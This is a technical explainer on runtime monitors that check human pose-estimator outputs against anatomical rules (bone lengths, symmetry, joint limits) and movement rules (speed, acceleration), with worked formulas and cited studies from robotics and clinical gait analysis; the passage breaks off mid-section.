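# Runtime monitors that check learned pose estimates against anatomical and kinematic rules

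## Pose estimators and runtime monitors: what they are and how they fit together

A pose estimator is a neural network that takes an image of a person and outputs the positions of the body's joints. Each located point, such as the left wrist, is called a keypoint, and its position is given in pixels (2D) or metres (3D). A segment is the straight line between two connected keypoints and represents a bone or part of a limb. Robot makers, clinics and fitness apps use pose estimators because they need only a camera and no markers on the skin. However, a pose with the wrist in the wrong place has the same format as a correct one, so the program that receives it cannot directly tell them apart.

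A runtime monitor is a second program that tests every output while the system runs and raises an alarm when a test fails. A rule-based pose monitor tests each pose against facts about bodies that hold whatever the image shows. Anatomical rules limit a single pose. For example, a forearm has a certain length, and a knee does not bend forwards. Kinematic rules limit the change from one pose to the next, since a wrist does not move a metre between two frames. A pose that breaks no rules is plausible, but it is correct only if it is also close enough to the person's true pose for the task.

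### One frame in a robot cell

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that works beside a person while a colour-and-depth camera films the scene. For each frame, an adapted version of the estimator YOLO26 locates 13 joints in the colour image. The program then looks up each joint's distance in the depth image to turn the 2D keypoints into a 3D pose.

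The monitors run at this point, before anything acts on the pose. One is a rule that rejects any 3D pose whose depth differs from the median depth by more than 0.8 m. Another uses the network's gradients to score how far the image departs from the training data. If either raises an alarm, the system replaces the rejected pose with one predicted from earlier frames. A separate network forecasts the person's movements, and a safety controller checks whether the space the person could occupy overlaps the space the robot would sweep while braking. If it does, the robot follows the last path the controller verified, which ends in a stop. In every trial with the real robot, it had stopped before the person could reach it.

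The chain took a median of 66 milliseconds per frame. Estimating the 2D pose took 13 milliseconds, and running the gradient-based monitor on that estimate took 36. The depth rule needs only a few subtractions.

Many cells slow the robot before they stop it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the usual form for two working factory cells. With *d* the smallest distance between person and robot, the robot runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed:

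$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0} \quad \text{for } d_0 < d < d_1$$

The robot stops when the distance is below *d*₀ and runs at full speed when it is above *d*₁. Suppose *d*₀ is 1.5 m and *d*₁ is 2.5 m. If a worker's nearest hand is 2 m away, the robot should run at half speed. If a pose estimate put that hand 40 cm too far away, the robot would run at 90 per cent of full speed. Yahia, Haubeil and colleagues report errors of this kind in *A Novel 3D Sensing Framework for Safety Monitoring in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They filmed a walking person whose right hand should have been about 2 m from the camera. An earlier YOLO model misidentified the hand at three points in the recording, which caused large depth errors.

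In the two factory cells, a laser scanner measures *d*. The camera only collects the workers' positions over several shifts, and a safety engineer reviews any zone changes those positions suggest. According to Bajrami and colleagues, the companies would not have allowed the installation without this separation between the camera and the safety decision. Where a pose does feed that decision, a monitor has to provide part of the protection that the separation provides here.

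Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they examine. Some compare the operating conditions with those the designers specified, some compare the input with the training data, and some look for signs of error in the network's internal values or its output. Monitors that check poses against rules about the body belong to the last group, as consistency checks. They note that such checks tend to suit only one application and to require expert knowledge of it. For human poses, much of that knowledge comes from anatomy and biomechanics.

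### Two routes to a pose

The first route usually begins with heatmaps. *RSPose* (Keles, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network outputs one grid per joint, commonly 64 by 48 cells, and each cell holds a number for how likely the joint is to lie there. The cell with the highest number becomes the keypoint, and that number serves as the estimator's confidence score for it. In training, the target grid has a smooth bump centred on the spot an annotator marked, and the network learns to reproduce this grid by minimising the squared difference over all cells.

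That objective does not directly reward a model for giving more accurate keypoints higher peaks. When Keles and colleagues added training terms that reward this, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose by more than 16 percentage points. A confidence score from ordinary heatmap training is therefore a less reliable indicator of error than its name suggests.

Other estimators produce different scores, or none. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a network that outputs coordinates directly, without heatmaps, and learns a probability distribution around each one. *Physics Informed Human Posture Estimation Based on 3D Landmarks from Monocular RGB-Videos* (2025) explains that BlazePose, a lightweight estimator for phones and laptops, gives each keypoint a visibility score for whether it is in the frame and unobstructed, and a presence score for whether it is in the frame at all.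 Neither score measures how far the estimated keypoint is from its true position. SMPLest-X supplies no score per keypoint, so *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (2026) assumed a confidence of 1 for every keypoint.

With a single ordinary camera, a second network then has to convert the 2D keypoints to 3D. *DSR-Net* (2026) describes this step, called lifting, as a dominant line of research because it is cheap and widely applicable. The lifting network receives only the keypoints, so it loses image cues such as which limb hides which. *PoseBench3D* (2025) links that loss to poor results on recordings unlike the training data.

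The second route fits a parametric body model, a digital body that a few numbers describe. SMPL, the best known, starts from a template surface of 6,890 points. Yahia and colleagues set out how it works: ten shape numbers *β* make the body taller or heavier, and 72 pose numbers *θ* give the rotation of 24 joints, three numbers each. The model first adjusts the template $\bar{T}$ for shape and pose, then rotates the parts about the joints:

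$$T_p = \bar{T} + B_S(\beta) + B_P(\theta), \qquad M = W(T_p, \theta, \beta)$$

The joint positions are calculated from the finished surface *M*. The network estimates *β*, *θ* and the body's scale and position in the image, and any values it outputs produce a surface that looks like a body.

A recent example is Meta's SAM 3D Body, which Yang, Kukreja and colleagues (*SAM 3D Body*, 2026) introduced as the state of the art for recovering a body from one photograph. In a test on nine people, *Direct Clinical Joint Angle Extraction from Parametric Body Model Rotation Matrices* (2026) found that its mean joint-angle error was 4.66 degrees, compared with 4.50 for GEM-X, a rival that also uses neighbouring frames. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. An estimate can look like a plausible human body and still have the wrong shape or pose. *Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in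 SAM 3D Body* (Aiersilan, Cheng and Hahn, 2026) found that the model smooths away scoliosis and age-related muscle loss even when the photograph shows them plainly. *PISC* (Kozik, Buś and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which an SMPL-based estimator wrongly predicted that a worker's right hand was raised.

### Measuring errors and alarms

The standard measure for 3D poses is the mean per-joint position error, or MPJPE. It averages the distance between the estimated position $\hat{p}$ and the true position *p* over all *J* joints and *N* frames:

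$$\text{MPJPE} = \frac{1}{NJ}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lVert \hat{p}_{ij} - p_{ij}\rVert$$

The true positions normally come from a laboratory motion-capture system. Before computing the figure, researchers usually shift both skeletons so that their hips coincide. An estimate that places the whole person half a metre too far from the robot can therefore score perfectly. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) is the share of estimated keypoints that fall within a fixed distance of their true positions, often 150 mm in 3D.

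Both measures can hide the errors that a monitor most needs to catch. If 16 of a skeleton's 17 joints are off by 10 mm and the other, a wrist, is off by half a metre, the MPJPE is 39 mm, which would be a good result for a lifting network, and the PCK is 94 per cent.

The usual accuracy measure for 2D keypoints is average precision on COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. This measure scales each error by the person's size in the image, and it is higher when better poses receive higher confidence scores. The best model from Keles and colleagues scored 79.9 out of 100. Clinics prefer the angle error, which is the average difference in degrees between estimated and true joint angles.

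Two measures of a monitor's performance are sensitivity, the share of incorrect estimates that raise an alarm, and specificity, the share of correct estimates that raise none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 frames are incorrect, and a monitor raises alarms on 15 of them and on 49 of the 980 correct frames. Its sensitivity is 75 per cent and its specificity is 95 per cent, but 49 of its 64 alarms are false. Each false alarm reduces availability, the share of time in which the system has an accepted estimate and can keep working. According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a good monitor should increase safety without reducing availability.

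Many monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

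A monitor's score depends on what counts as a bad case. Thumm and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9976 for their image monitor, with pictures from a tiger-pose dataset as the bad cases, and 0.9858 for their motion monitor, with sequences shuffled in time. On ordinary test recordings of people, discarding the flagged inputs removed 2 of 436 prediction failures. The monitors recognised strange inputs very well, but nearly all the failures came from inputs that were not strange. This is why Dario and colleagues insist on judging monitors of a network's behaviour by whether the network's output was correct.

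### Why the bones change length

Most keypoint networks estimate the wrist and elbow as separate outputs, without constraining the distance between them. Leuthold and colleagues observe that BlazePose has no explicit body constraints and that its bone lengths vary from frame to frame. *Scalable Injury-Risk Screening in Baseball Pitching From Broadcast Video* (2026) reports the same of raw 3D estimates of pitchers, along with jitter and false differences between left and right.

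More training data would not cure this. Rommel, Letzelter and colleagues (2023), in *ManiPose*, proved that a lifting network which minimises squared position error, and gives one answer per image, must get segment lengths wrong. The reason is depth. Imagine a 30 cm forearm that spans 18 cm across the camera's view. By Pythagoras, the wrist is 24 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 24 cm farther away, and the 2D keypoints fit both. If the two are equally likely, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average, which puts the wrist at the elbow's depth and shrinks the forearm to 18 cm. In general, for the vector *v* along a segment of true length *s* and the 2D input *x*:

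$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] \rVert^2 < \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v \rVert^2 \mid x\right] = s^2$$

The inequality holds whenever the input does not determine the segment's direction. This ambiguity changes as the person moves, so the estimated length changes too.

On Human3.6M, a standard set of indoor recordings, MixSTE had the lowest mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) of the compared networks that give a single estimate, at 40.9 mm, but its segment lengths varied over time with a standard deviation of 9.9 mm. Anatomy3D, which builds bone lengths into its design, reduced that standard deviation to 2.0 mm but had a higher MPJPE of 44.1 mm. MixSTE's largest errors were in the forearm and lower leg.

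Body models largely avoid the problem because the shape numbers fix the limb lengths, as long as those numbers stay the same across frames. For the other estimators, the result makes segment length worth checking, since a shrunken forearm is a sign that its depth is uncertain. A length rule also needs some tolerance, or it will raise alarms even when the network is working as well as it can.

### Training penalties, corrections and proofs

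Researchers also use knowledge of the skeleton to train networks and to correct their output, and they can prove some properties of a network before deployment, but these methods are not monitoring.

A training penalty adds a term to the quantity that the network minimises while it learns. *StarPose* (2025) penalises bone lengths that vary across a window of frames and limbs that differ between left and right. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing checks whether later poses follow the same rules. When Rommel and colleagues added such a term to MixSTE, the variation in bone length fell only from 9.9 to 7.3 mm, and the mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) rose from 40.9 to 42.3 mm.

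A correction step runs on every frame and changes the pose before passing it on. The method of Leuthold and colleagues searches for the pose that best reconciles BlazePose's 2D and 3D outputs with the expected bone proportions. It lowered the MPJPE by 10.2 per cent and the angle error by 16.6 per cent. However, a correction can hide an error without fixing it. For example, a wrist on the wrong side of the body may be moved until the forearm has the right length, yet still be on the wrong side. A monitor that checks bone lengths should therefore test the pose before it is corrected.

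A proof made in advance covers a set of images. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, take one image with known keypoints and several altered copies, and consider every blend of them. Their program searches for a blend that could push the keypoints outside a permitted joint error. If none exists, the network is guaranteed to stay within that error on the whole set. The guarantee doesn't cover images outside the set, which will include new frames from a workshop. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, bound the camera's pose for each new image, but their method needs a target of known geometry, such as runway markings, and a person has no such fixed geometry.

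### What a wrong pose costs

In a robot cell, a misplaced hand can leave the arm moving too fast beside a person, or stop production for no reason.

In a gait clinic, an error in the pose estimate can hide the sign a therapist is looking for. Delaplace, Piche and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics*, reviewed 117 validation studies and found typical errors of 5 to 6 degrees for leg joints seen from the side. A common clinical benchmark treats errors above 5 degrees as likely to mislead. Sideways and twisting movements, which mark many neurological disorders, had been tested much less.

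If exercise-coaching software gets a joint angle wrong, it will correct a good squat or approve a harmful one. Leuthold and colleagues cite 12 degrees as the largest acceptable error for physiotherapy. A car may brake too late for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb if it gets the position of their legs wrong.

In animal research, a wrong keypoint is recorded as a movement the animal never made. The error can come from the human labels as well as the network. *Object Agnostic 3D Lifting in Space and Time* (2024) reports that noise in hand annotation sometimes made an animal's bones change length over time, and describes refitting the poses with each bone fixed at its first-frame length.

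## Anatomical rules: segment lengths, proportions and joint limits

The monitor checks a pose against an anatomical rule by computing a length, proportion or angle from the keypoints and comparing it with a permitted range.

### Lengths and proportions

The simplest rule limits the length of a segment. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the 3D positions of its two keypoints, the rule is:

$$\ell_{\min} \le \lVert p_a - p_b \rVert \le \ell_{\max}$$

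Limits on limb length can come from a population or from the person in view. In *A Baseline for Cross-Database 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Rapczyński, Werner and colleagues (2021) used population limits to clean their training data. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each limb's length over a whole dataset and discarded every pose with a limb more than three standard deviations from its mean. Such a range has to fit both short and tall people, so it allows large errors in someone of average height.

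A range taken from the person being tracked can be much narrower. For *A Human Motion Data Capture Study*, a team at the University of Liverpool recorded rehabilitation exercises that begin in a T-pose. The team measured each bone in the first frame and marked a joint as untracked whenever the length of the bone leading to it later differed by more than 1 per cent. For a 25 cm forearm, that allows a difference of 2.5 mm. Segment lengths from the lifting network MixSTE had a standard deviation of 9.9 mm, so this rule would reject most of its poses. Any error in the first-frame measurements also affects every later check.

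Some body segments change length as a healthy person moves. Raising an arm moves the shoulder joint, which changes the distance between the shoulders and the distance from shoulder to hip. Leuthold and colleagues recorded this effect and fitted curves that predict the trunk's measurements from the angle of each arm. A fixed length range suits the upper arm, forearm, thigh and shin better than the trunk.

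A symmetry rule compares a limb segment with its partner on the other side of the body:

$$\frac{|\ell_{\text{left}} - \ell_{\text{right}}|}{\min(\ell_{\text{left}}, \ell_{\text{right}})} \le \tau$$

A proportion rule compares the upper and lower parts of the same limb:

$$r_{\min} \le \frac{\ell_{\text{upper}}}{\ell_{\text{lower}}} \le r_{\max}$$

Proportion and joint-limit checks do not need the person's height, so they work with estimators that output poses in arbitrary units. But they cannot detect errors in overall size, so an otherwise correct pose at twice its true size passes both.

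Leuthold and colleagues divide each bone's length by the combined length of the pelvis and the eight long limb segments. If the resulting ratio differs by more than 15 per cent from its starting value, their program leaves the measurement out of its running estimate of the person's proportions but doesn't reject the pose.

### Joint angles

For the elbow, let *u* be the vector from elbow to shoulder and *v* the vector from elbow to wrist. The angle rule is:

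$$\theta = \arccos \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \theta_{\min} \le \theta \le \theta_{\max}$$

A straight arm gives 180 degrees. The formula does not show which way a joint bends. A knee bent 30 degrees backwards, the normal direction, and a knee bent 30 degrees forwards both give 150 degrees. To tell them apart, the monitor needs to know which way the front of the thigh faces, but the hip and knee keypoints do not determine the thigh's rotation about its long axis.

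*HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark that applies anatomical rules to people in AI-generated videos, uses a fuller skeleton from the biomechanics program OpenSim. Its knee is a hinge with a signed angle, so bending the wrong way gives a negative number. The benchmark widens each joint's range by 15 degrees to allow for fitting errors and measures any excess:

$$\Delta = \max\{0,\; \theta - (\theta_{\max} + 15^\circ),\; (\theta_{\min} - 15^\circ) - \theta\}$$

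The rule counts a violation when Δ is more than 5 per cent of half the joint's range. If an elbow can bend from 0 degrees (straight) to 150 degrees, half the range is 75 degrees and 5 per cent of that is 3.75, so the elbow has to bend more than 18.75 degrees the wrong way to count as a violation.

The following example applies all these rules to one arm. The upper arm is 30 cm long and the forearm 26 cm. With the elbow at (0, 0, 0), the shoulder is at (0, 30, 0) and the wrist at (24, 10, 0), where the third number is depth. The network gets the wrist's depth wrong by 30 cm and outputs (24, 10, 30). This makes the forearm √(24² + 10² + 30²) = 39.7 cm long, which any reasonable length range excludes. It is 53 per cent longer than the other forearm, so the symmetry rule flags it only if its tolerance is below 53 per cent. The ratio of upper arm to forearm falls from 1.15 to 0.76. The elbow angle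 changes from 67 degrees to 75, which is still ordinary, so the angle rule misses the error.

If the estimator outputs a body surface, a monitor can also test whether body parts pass through each other. *HumanScore* calculates the percentage of surface triangles that collide, ignores values up to 1 per cent and treats 3 per cent as severe. The benchmark is designed to find faults in videos, and it switched from the estimator HMR-2.0 to another because HMR-2.0's surfaces often intersected regardless of what the person in the video was doing. Those intersections would have been useful alarms for a runtime monitor, which looks for faults in the estimator.

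### What a flat image hides

In a 2D image, a limb that points towards the camera looks short. If *L* is a segment's true length, *φ* its tilt out of the image plane and *s* the number of pixels per centimetre at the person's distance, its length in the image is approximately:

$$\ell_{\text{2D}} = s \, L \cos\varphi \;\le\; s \, L$$

The true length therefore sets only an upper limit. At 2 pixels per centimetre, the 26 cm forearm can span at most 52 pixels, so an estimate of 70 pixels is wrong. An estimate of 20 pixels might mean that the network put the wrist too close to the elbow, but it also fits a correct forearm tilted 67 degrees out of the image plane, so a length rule cannot reject it.

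Symmetry and proportion rules are even less reliable. When someone points one arm at the camera and lets the other hang, one forearm may span 20 pixels and the other 52, which makes the second appear 160 per cent longer even though the pose is correct. Rules on 2D joint angles are no more reliable. *HumanScore* tried thresholds on these angles and dropped them because foreshortening and hidden limbs produced false violations, and the right threshold changed with the camera's position.

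Even the upper limit needs a margin, because the formula uses one scale for the whole body. If a person stands 2 m from the camera and holds a forearm across the view, 50 cm in front of the chest, the forearm is 1.5 m away and looks a third longer than the formula allows. Klug, Einfalt and colleagues (2020), in *Error Bounds of Projection Models in Weakly Supervised 3D Human Pose Estimation*, derived the smallest errors that such simplified projections must cause.

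If the monitor has an estimate of the tilt, it can divide the projected length by cos *φ* to recover the true length. This works well only for small tilts. An error of one degree in the tilt changes the recovered length by about 2 per cent at 50 degrees and about 10 per cent at 80 degrees. Leuthold and colleagues do not update their proportions from limbs tilted by more than 50 degrees.

### Limits that depend on the neighbouring joint

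A fixed range for each joint is too crude because a joint's range depends on the position of the adjacent joint. For example, how far a person can bend an elbow depends on whether the arm is in front of the body or behind the back. A range wide enough for every upper arm position will accept forearm positions that are impossible in most of them.

Medical textbooks give joint limits for only a few positions, so Akhter and Black (2015) collected their own data for *Pose-Conditioned Joint Angle Limits for 3D Human Pose Reconstruction*. They recorded 110 minutes of motion capture of gymnasts, martial artists and other flexible people. Each participant held the upper arm still, bent and straightened the forearm as far as it would go, and turned it inwards and outwards. The participants repeated this with the upper arm in many positions, did the same with the legs, and then performed stretching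 exercises.

From these data, Akhter and Black built a function that takes a pose and marks each bone as valid or invalid. It describes each bone's direction relative to the body, so turning the whole person doesn't change the result. For the upper arms, thighs and head, it uses two angles, like latitude and longitude, to assign the direction to a cell in a grid. The bone is valid if someone in the recordings held it in a direction within that cell.

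For the other bones, the test depends on where the parent bone is. With the upper arm in a given cell, the recorded forearm directions cover only part of a sphere around the elbow. Akhter and Black fit a plane that has all these directions on one side, project them onto it and draw a box around the projections. A new forearm direction *b* is valid if its projection falls inside the box and if it lies on the correct side of the plane:

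$$b^{\mathsf T} n + d < 0$$

Here *n* is the direction perpendicular to the plane and *d* sets the plane's distance from the elbow. The function needs only two keypoints per bone, so it can run on the output of an ordinary 3D keypoint network.

These limits can also help determine which end of a foreshortened limb segment is nearer to the camera. The forearm that spans 20 pixels must have its wrist either 24 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 24 cm farther away. Akhter and Black try every combination of nearer and farther along an arm or leg. If no valid combination has the wrist farther away, it must be nearer. For many poses, both remain possible even with the limits.

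Two comparisons with the CMU collection, a large and widely used set of motion recordings, show how far such limits depend on their data. When Akhter and Black learned limits from CMU, those limits rejected about 12 per cent of the new recordings, although real people had performed all the movements. Their own limits rejected about 8 per cent of the 9.5 hours of CMU data. They found many mislabelled markers in the CMU recordings, so some of those rejections were correct, but they don't say how many of the rest were ordinary poses that their gymnasts did not perform. They also warn that a moving body can reach positions that it could not hold still.

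The limits are still in use. In *Beyond MoCap*, Yan, He and Tai (2026) made new poses by swapping limbs between recorded poses and by randomly changing bone directions while keeping bone lengths fixed. They kept a new pose only if its validity score was at least as high as that of the pose it came from, and 67 per cent qualified. All the new poses would have passed a length rule, including the third that were rejected for how their limbs were arranged. Because the filter compares each new pose with its original, some of the rejected poses may have been unusual but not impossible.

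*HumanScore* rejects Akhter and Black's limits, partly because a learned score covers the whole pose and does not show which joint is at fault. That is true of a single plausibility score, but Akhter and Black's original function gives a result for each bone. The paper's other objections, that the limits are specific to one skeleton and change with the recordings used to learn them, are harder to answer. A monitor's designer must choose between fixed ranges, which are easy to explain but miss impossible combinations of joint angles, and conditional limits, which catch more of these combinations but must be converted for each new skeleton.

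### The Magdeburg test

Rapczyński and colleagues, at the University of Magdeburg, built an early validator from symmetry and proportion rules alone. It works in three steps:

1. Measure both upper arms, both forearms, both thighs and both shins in the estimated 3D pose.
2. Compare them in eight pairs: upper with lower in each of the four limbs, and left with right for each of the four kinds of segment. For each pair, express the difference as a percentage of the shorter segment.
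3. Reject the pose if any of the eight differences is greater than 100 per cent, which means that one segment is more than twice as long as the other.

They tried it on a small lifting network, trained on one of three datasets and tested on each of them. HumanEva-I is the smallest, with four people who always stand upright. Human3.6M has eleven people, and Panoptic has more than a hundred. Some tests used exact 2D keypoints as input, and others used keypoints from OpenPose, a popular 2D estimator. These are five of the fifteen combinations:

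| Training data | Test data | Poses rejected | Mean error, all poses | Mean error, accepted poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEva-I | Panoptic | 20.7% | 152.7 mm | 138.6 mm |
| HumanEva-I | Human3.6M | 13.8% | 170.3 mm | 155.4 mm |
| Panoptic | HumanEva-I with OpenPose | 15.6% | 126.1 mm | 113.9 mm |
| Human3.6M | Panoptic | 2.2% | 89.2 mm | 88.9 mm |
| Human3.6M | Human3.6M | 0.3% | 55.2 mm | 54.9 mm |

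Across all fifteen, the test rejected 0.3 to 20.7 per cent of poses, and the mean error fell by 0.3 to 9.9 per cent. It rejected the largest share when the network was given poses unlike its training data or keypoints from poor video. Most rejected poses had at least one joint at a badly wrong depth.

The error fell because the rejected poses no longer counted towards the average. From the figures in the first row, the rejected poses had a mean error of about 207 mm, compared with 139 mm for the accepted ones. The rejected poses were therefore worse on average, but the test also accepted many bad ones. In the fourth row, the rejected poses had a mean error of about 103 mm, not much worse than the 89 mm for the accepted ones. Rapczyński and colleagues reported average errors but not how many rejected poses were correct, so these results do not provide a false-alarm rate.

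The limit of 100 per cent is very loose. In the body-measurement dataset ANSUR2, as tabulated by Leuthold and colleagues, the upper arm is 26 per cent longer than the forearm and the thigh 5 per cent longer than the shin. In the arm example above, the 30 cm depth error produces differences of 53 and 32 per cent, so the pose passes. With that forearm lying flat across the camera's view, the test would not reject the pose until the wrist's depth was wrong by 45 cm. The pose would also pass if uncertainty about depth led the network to shrink the 26 cm forearm to 18 cm, since the differences would be 67 per cent from the upper arm and 44 per cent from the other forearm.

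### The Fraunhofer test

*Verification and Regularization Method for 3D-Human Body Pose Estimation* (Denecke, Jauch and Link, 2021) addresses a different error, the "ghost", which is a person the system detects where nobody is present. Denecke, Jauch and Link intended the method for workplace safety with stereo cameras.

Their method compares each limb of a detected body with the sizes and proportions that are physically possible for humans and gives it an error value. It then combines the limb values into one for the whole body, and bodies whose combined value exceeds a threshold count as ghosts. On their dataset, they found a threshold that accepts 97 per cent of real persons. They also used the limb values to rate individual joints, which could help find bad training labels.

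The system must not delete a detection just because it triggers this alarm. A false alarm in the Magdeburg test discards one good pose, but here it could make the system treat a real worker as a ghost. A threshold that accepts 97 per cent of real persons would wrongly reject 30 of every 1,000 correct detections, and Denecke and colleagues note that safety applications need almost perfect detection. The threshold's usefulness also depends on the share of ghosts it rejects, which the 97 per cent figure does not measure.

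### From rejecting poses to correcting them

Since these two designs, much of the work with anatomical rules has aimed to correct poses or build better estimators. *2D Human Pose Estimation with Explicit Anatomical Keypoints Structure Constraints* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds limb length and direction to the training of 2D networks. *Enhancing 3D Human Pose Estimation* (Iravani, Hasecke and colleagues) adjusts poses after they have been estimated to keep limb proportions constant throughout a recording.

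*Scalable Injury-Risk Screening in Baseball Pitching From Broadcast Video* describes a correction that uses nearly all the rules. Working outwards from the pelvis, the program moves each joint along its estimated direction until the bone has the right length. It then searches for the joint angles that best fit the result within limits set for pitchers, and finally gives left and right limbs the same length. The corrected pose will pass a length or symmetry rule even if the original estimate was poor.

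The same is true of estimators that contain a rigid skeleton. In *Learning Biomechanically Plausible Human Motion from Sparse Radar Point Clouds* (2026), the bone lengths of such a model did not vary, while those of an unconstrained network varied by 1.1 cm. The rigid model's joints were still 6.2 to 6.9 cm from their true positions on average, depending on the viewing angle. The *HumanScore* team rejected SMPL with one body shape per video because it hides every change in length. Joint limits are still useful for SMPL because it lets every joint, including knees and elbows, rotate in three directions.

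*HumanScore* itself is the closest successor to the early validators, although it grades a finished video and not a live estimate. For each of nine major bones, it compares the length in every frame with the median over the video:

$$e_b(t) = \frac{|\ell_b(t) - L_b|}{L_b}, \qquad L_b = \operatorname{median}_t \, \ell_b(t)$$

It averages these deviations, and an average of 40 per cent or more scores zero out of 100. A runtime monitor using this rule would have to take the median over past frames only.

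The team tuned its tolerances on laboratory motion capture and then scored internet videos of real people. Joint angles scored 99.9, so the angle rule, with its 15-degree tolerance, almost never flagged a real person. Bone lengths scored 92.0, equivalent to an average deviation of 3.2 per cent. Real bones do not stretch, so this variation must come from the pose estimation. The deviation is three times the Liverpool tolerance, so a monitor using that tolerance would raise constant alarms on footage like this.

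### Mannequins, hidden legs and misplaced hips

A shop mannequin has limbs of human length, matching sides and joints in ordinary positions. If the estimator locates its joints accurately, the pose passes every anatomical rule, and the Fraunhofer test would accept the mannequin as a person. The rules are working as defined, because they check only the shape of a body. A robot that slows down for a mannequin loses some working time without injuring anyone.

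Many estimators output knees and ankles even when a desk hides them, and these guesses may well have realistic proportions. A rule that tests them can pass or fail regardless of where the real legs are, so it needs a third result, "not tested". The system in *Real-Time Automated Ergonomic Monitoring*, which assesses working postures, drops any calculation that involves a keypoint with a visibility score below 0.5. If the Magdeburg test did this for two hidden legs, only four of its eight comparisons would remain, all of them on the arms. A program that reported only "accepted" would hide the fact that the legs were not checked.

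Missing keypoints can also cause false alarms. The tracking software in the Liverpool study assigned the coordinates (0, 0, 0) to joints it could not locate. A length rule that treated this as a real position would measure a leg stretching to the origin.

Keypoints are distinct from anatomical joints, and datasets can define the same keypoint differently. Rapczyński and colleagues found that the average distance between the two hip points was 96 mm in HumanEva-I, 205 mm in Panoptic and 265 mm in Human3.6M. These differences come from how the datasets define the hip, since the people did not differ that much. A network learns the definition in its training data, so a monitor that uses a hip-width range from one dataset would reject nearly every correct pose from a network trained on another.

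Published body measurements do not solve this. ANSUR2 measures the pelvis at its outer sides, while BlazePose puts its hip points closer together. Leuthold and colleagues calculated that the pelvis accounts for 9.0 per cent of total bone length in ANSUR2 but 7.3 per cent in BlazePose. The BlazePose figure is 19 per cent lower, so with ANSUR2 as the reference, their 15 per cent rule would have discarded a typical person's pelvis measurement in every frame. They instead took their starting values from BlazePose's output on videos of eleven people standing upright.

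Part of the mismatch comes from the labels. *The influence of the marker set on inverse kinematics results* reports that crowd-workers without knowledge of biomechanics marked the keypoints in the large training collections. The mismatch also varies from person to person. *Evaluation and Error Characterization of a Multi-View 3D Markerless Motion Capture System* compares keypoints from MediaPipe Pose with joint positions from markers on the skin. Fixed offsets calculated for each person accounted for 37 per cent of the squared difference, while offsets shared by everyone accounted for only 21 per cent. Measuring segment lengths with the same estimator that the monitor will check removes the part of this error that is common to everyone. The tolerance has to cover the rest, unless the system can measure each new person before it starts.

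## Movement rules: jumps, speed, acceleration and left-right swaps

An estimated arm pose can satisfy every anatomical rule even if the arm was a metre away one frame earlier, so a monitor also needs kinematic rules.

### Displacement, speed and acceleration

Let $p_t$ be a keypoint's position in frame *t*, and Δ*t* the time between frames, which is 0.04 seconds at 25 frames a second. The simplest rules limit how far the keypoint moves, how fast it moves and how sharply its velocity changes:

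$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert \le d_{\max}, \qquad \frac{\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert}{\Delta t} \le v_{\max}, \qquad \frac{\lVert p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}\rVert}{\Delta t^2} \le a_{\max}$$

At a constant frame rate, the displacement and speed rules are the same test in different units. If the camera drops frames, the speed rule is safer because it allows more displacement over a longer gap. The acceleration rule needs the next frame, so its result comes one frame late.

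A displacement limit has to cover the farthest a joint can move between frames, plus the measurement error. *Gait Measurement System for the Multi-Target Stepping Task* calculates such a limit for legs tracked with a laser scanner. People walk at about 1.1 m/s and the swinging leg moves about twice as fast, so it travels roughly 10 cm in the 0.05 seconds between scans. Adding 5 cm for measurement error gives a search radius of 15 cm.

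The scale of a 2D image is often unknown, so monitors set movement limits in body lengths rather than centimetres. Sugiyama, Uno and Matsui (2023), in *Types of anomalies in two-dimensional video-based gait analysis in uncontrolled environments*, studied OpenPose keypoints from a public database of 10,307 people walking, filmed at 25 frames a second. They flagged any keypoint that moved at least half a trunk length between neighbouring frames, or 0.7 trunk lengths over two frames. For a 50 cm trunk, the first limit is 25 cm per frame, or 6.25 m/s, almost three times the speed of a swinging leg. Even so, the rule flagged at least one leg keypoint in 93 per cent of the walkers. This may be partly because they measured every position from the neck, so a misplaced neck keypoint makes all the others appear to jump.

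### How differencing amplifies noise

Subtracting one position from another combines the errors of both. Suppose each coordinate has an independent error in every frame, with a standard deviation σ of 1 cm. Variances of independent errors add, so the difference between two frames has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ². In the acceleration formula the middle frame counts twice, which multiplies its variance by four, and the total is σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ². Taking square roots and dividing by the time step gives:

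$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t} = \frac{1.41 \times 0.01}{0.04} \approx 0.35 \text{ m/s}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2} = \frac{2.45 \times 0.01}{0.0016} \approx 15 \text{ m/s}^2$$

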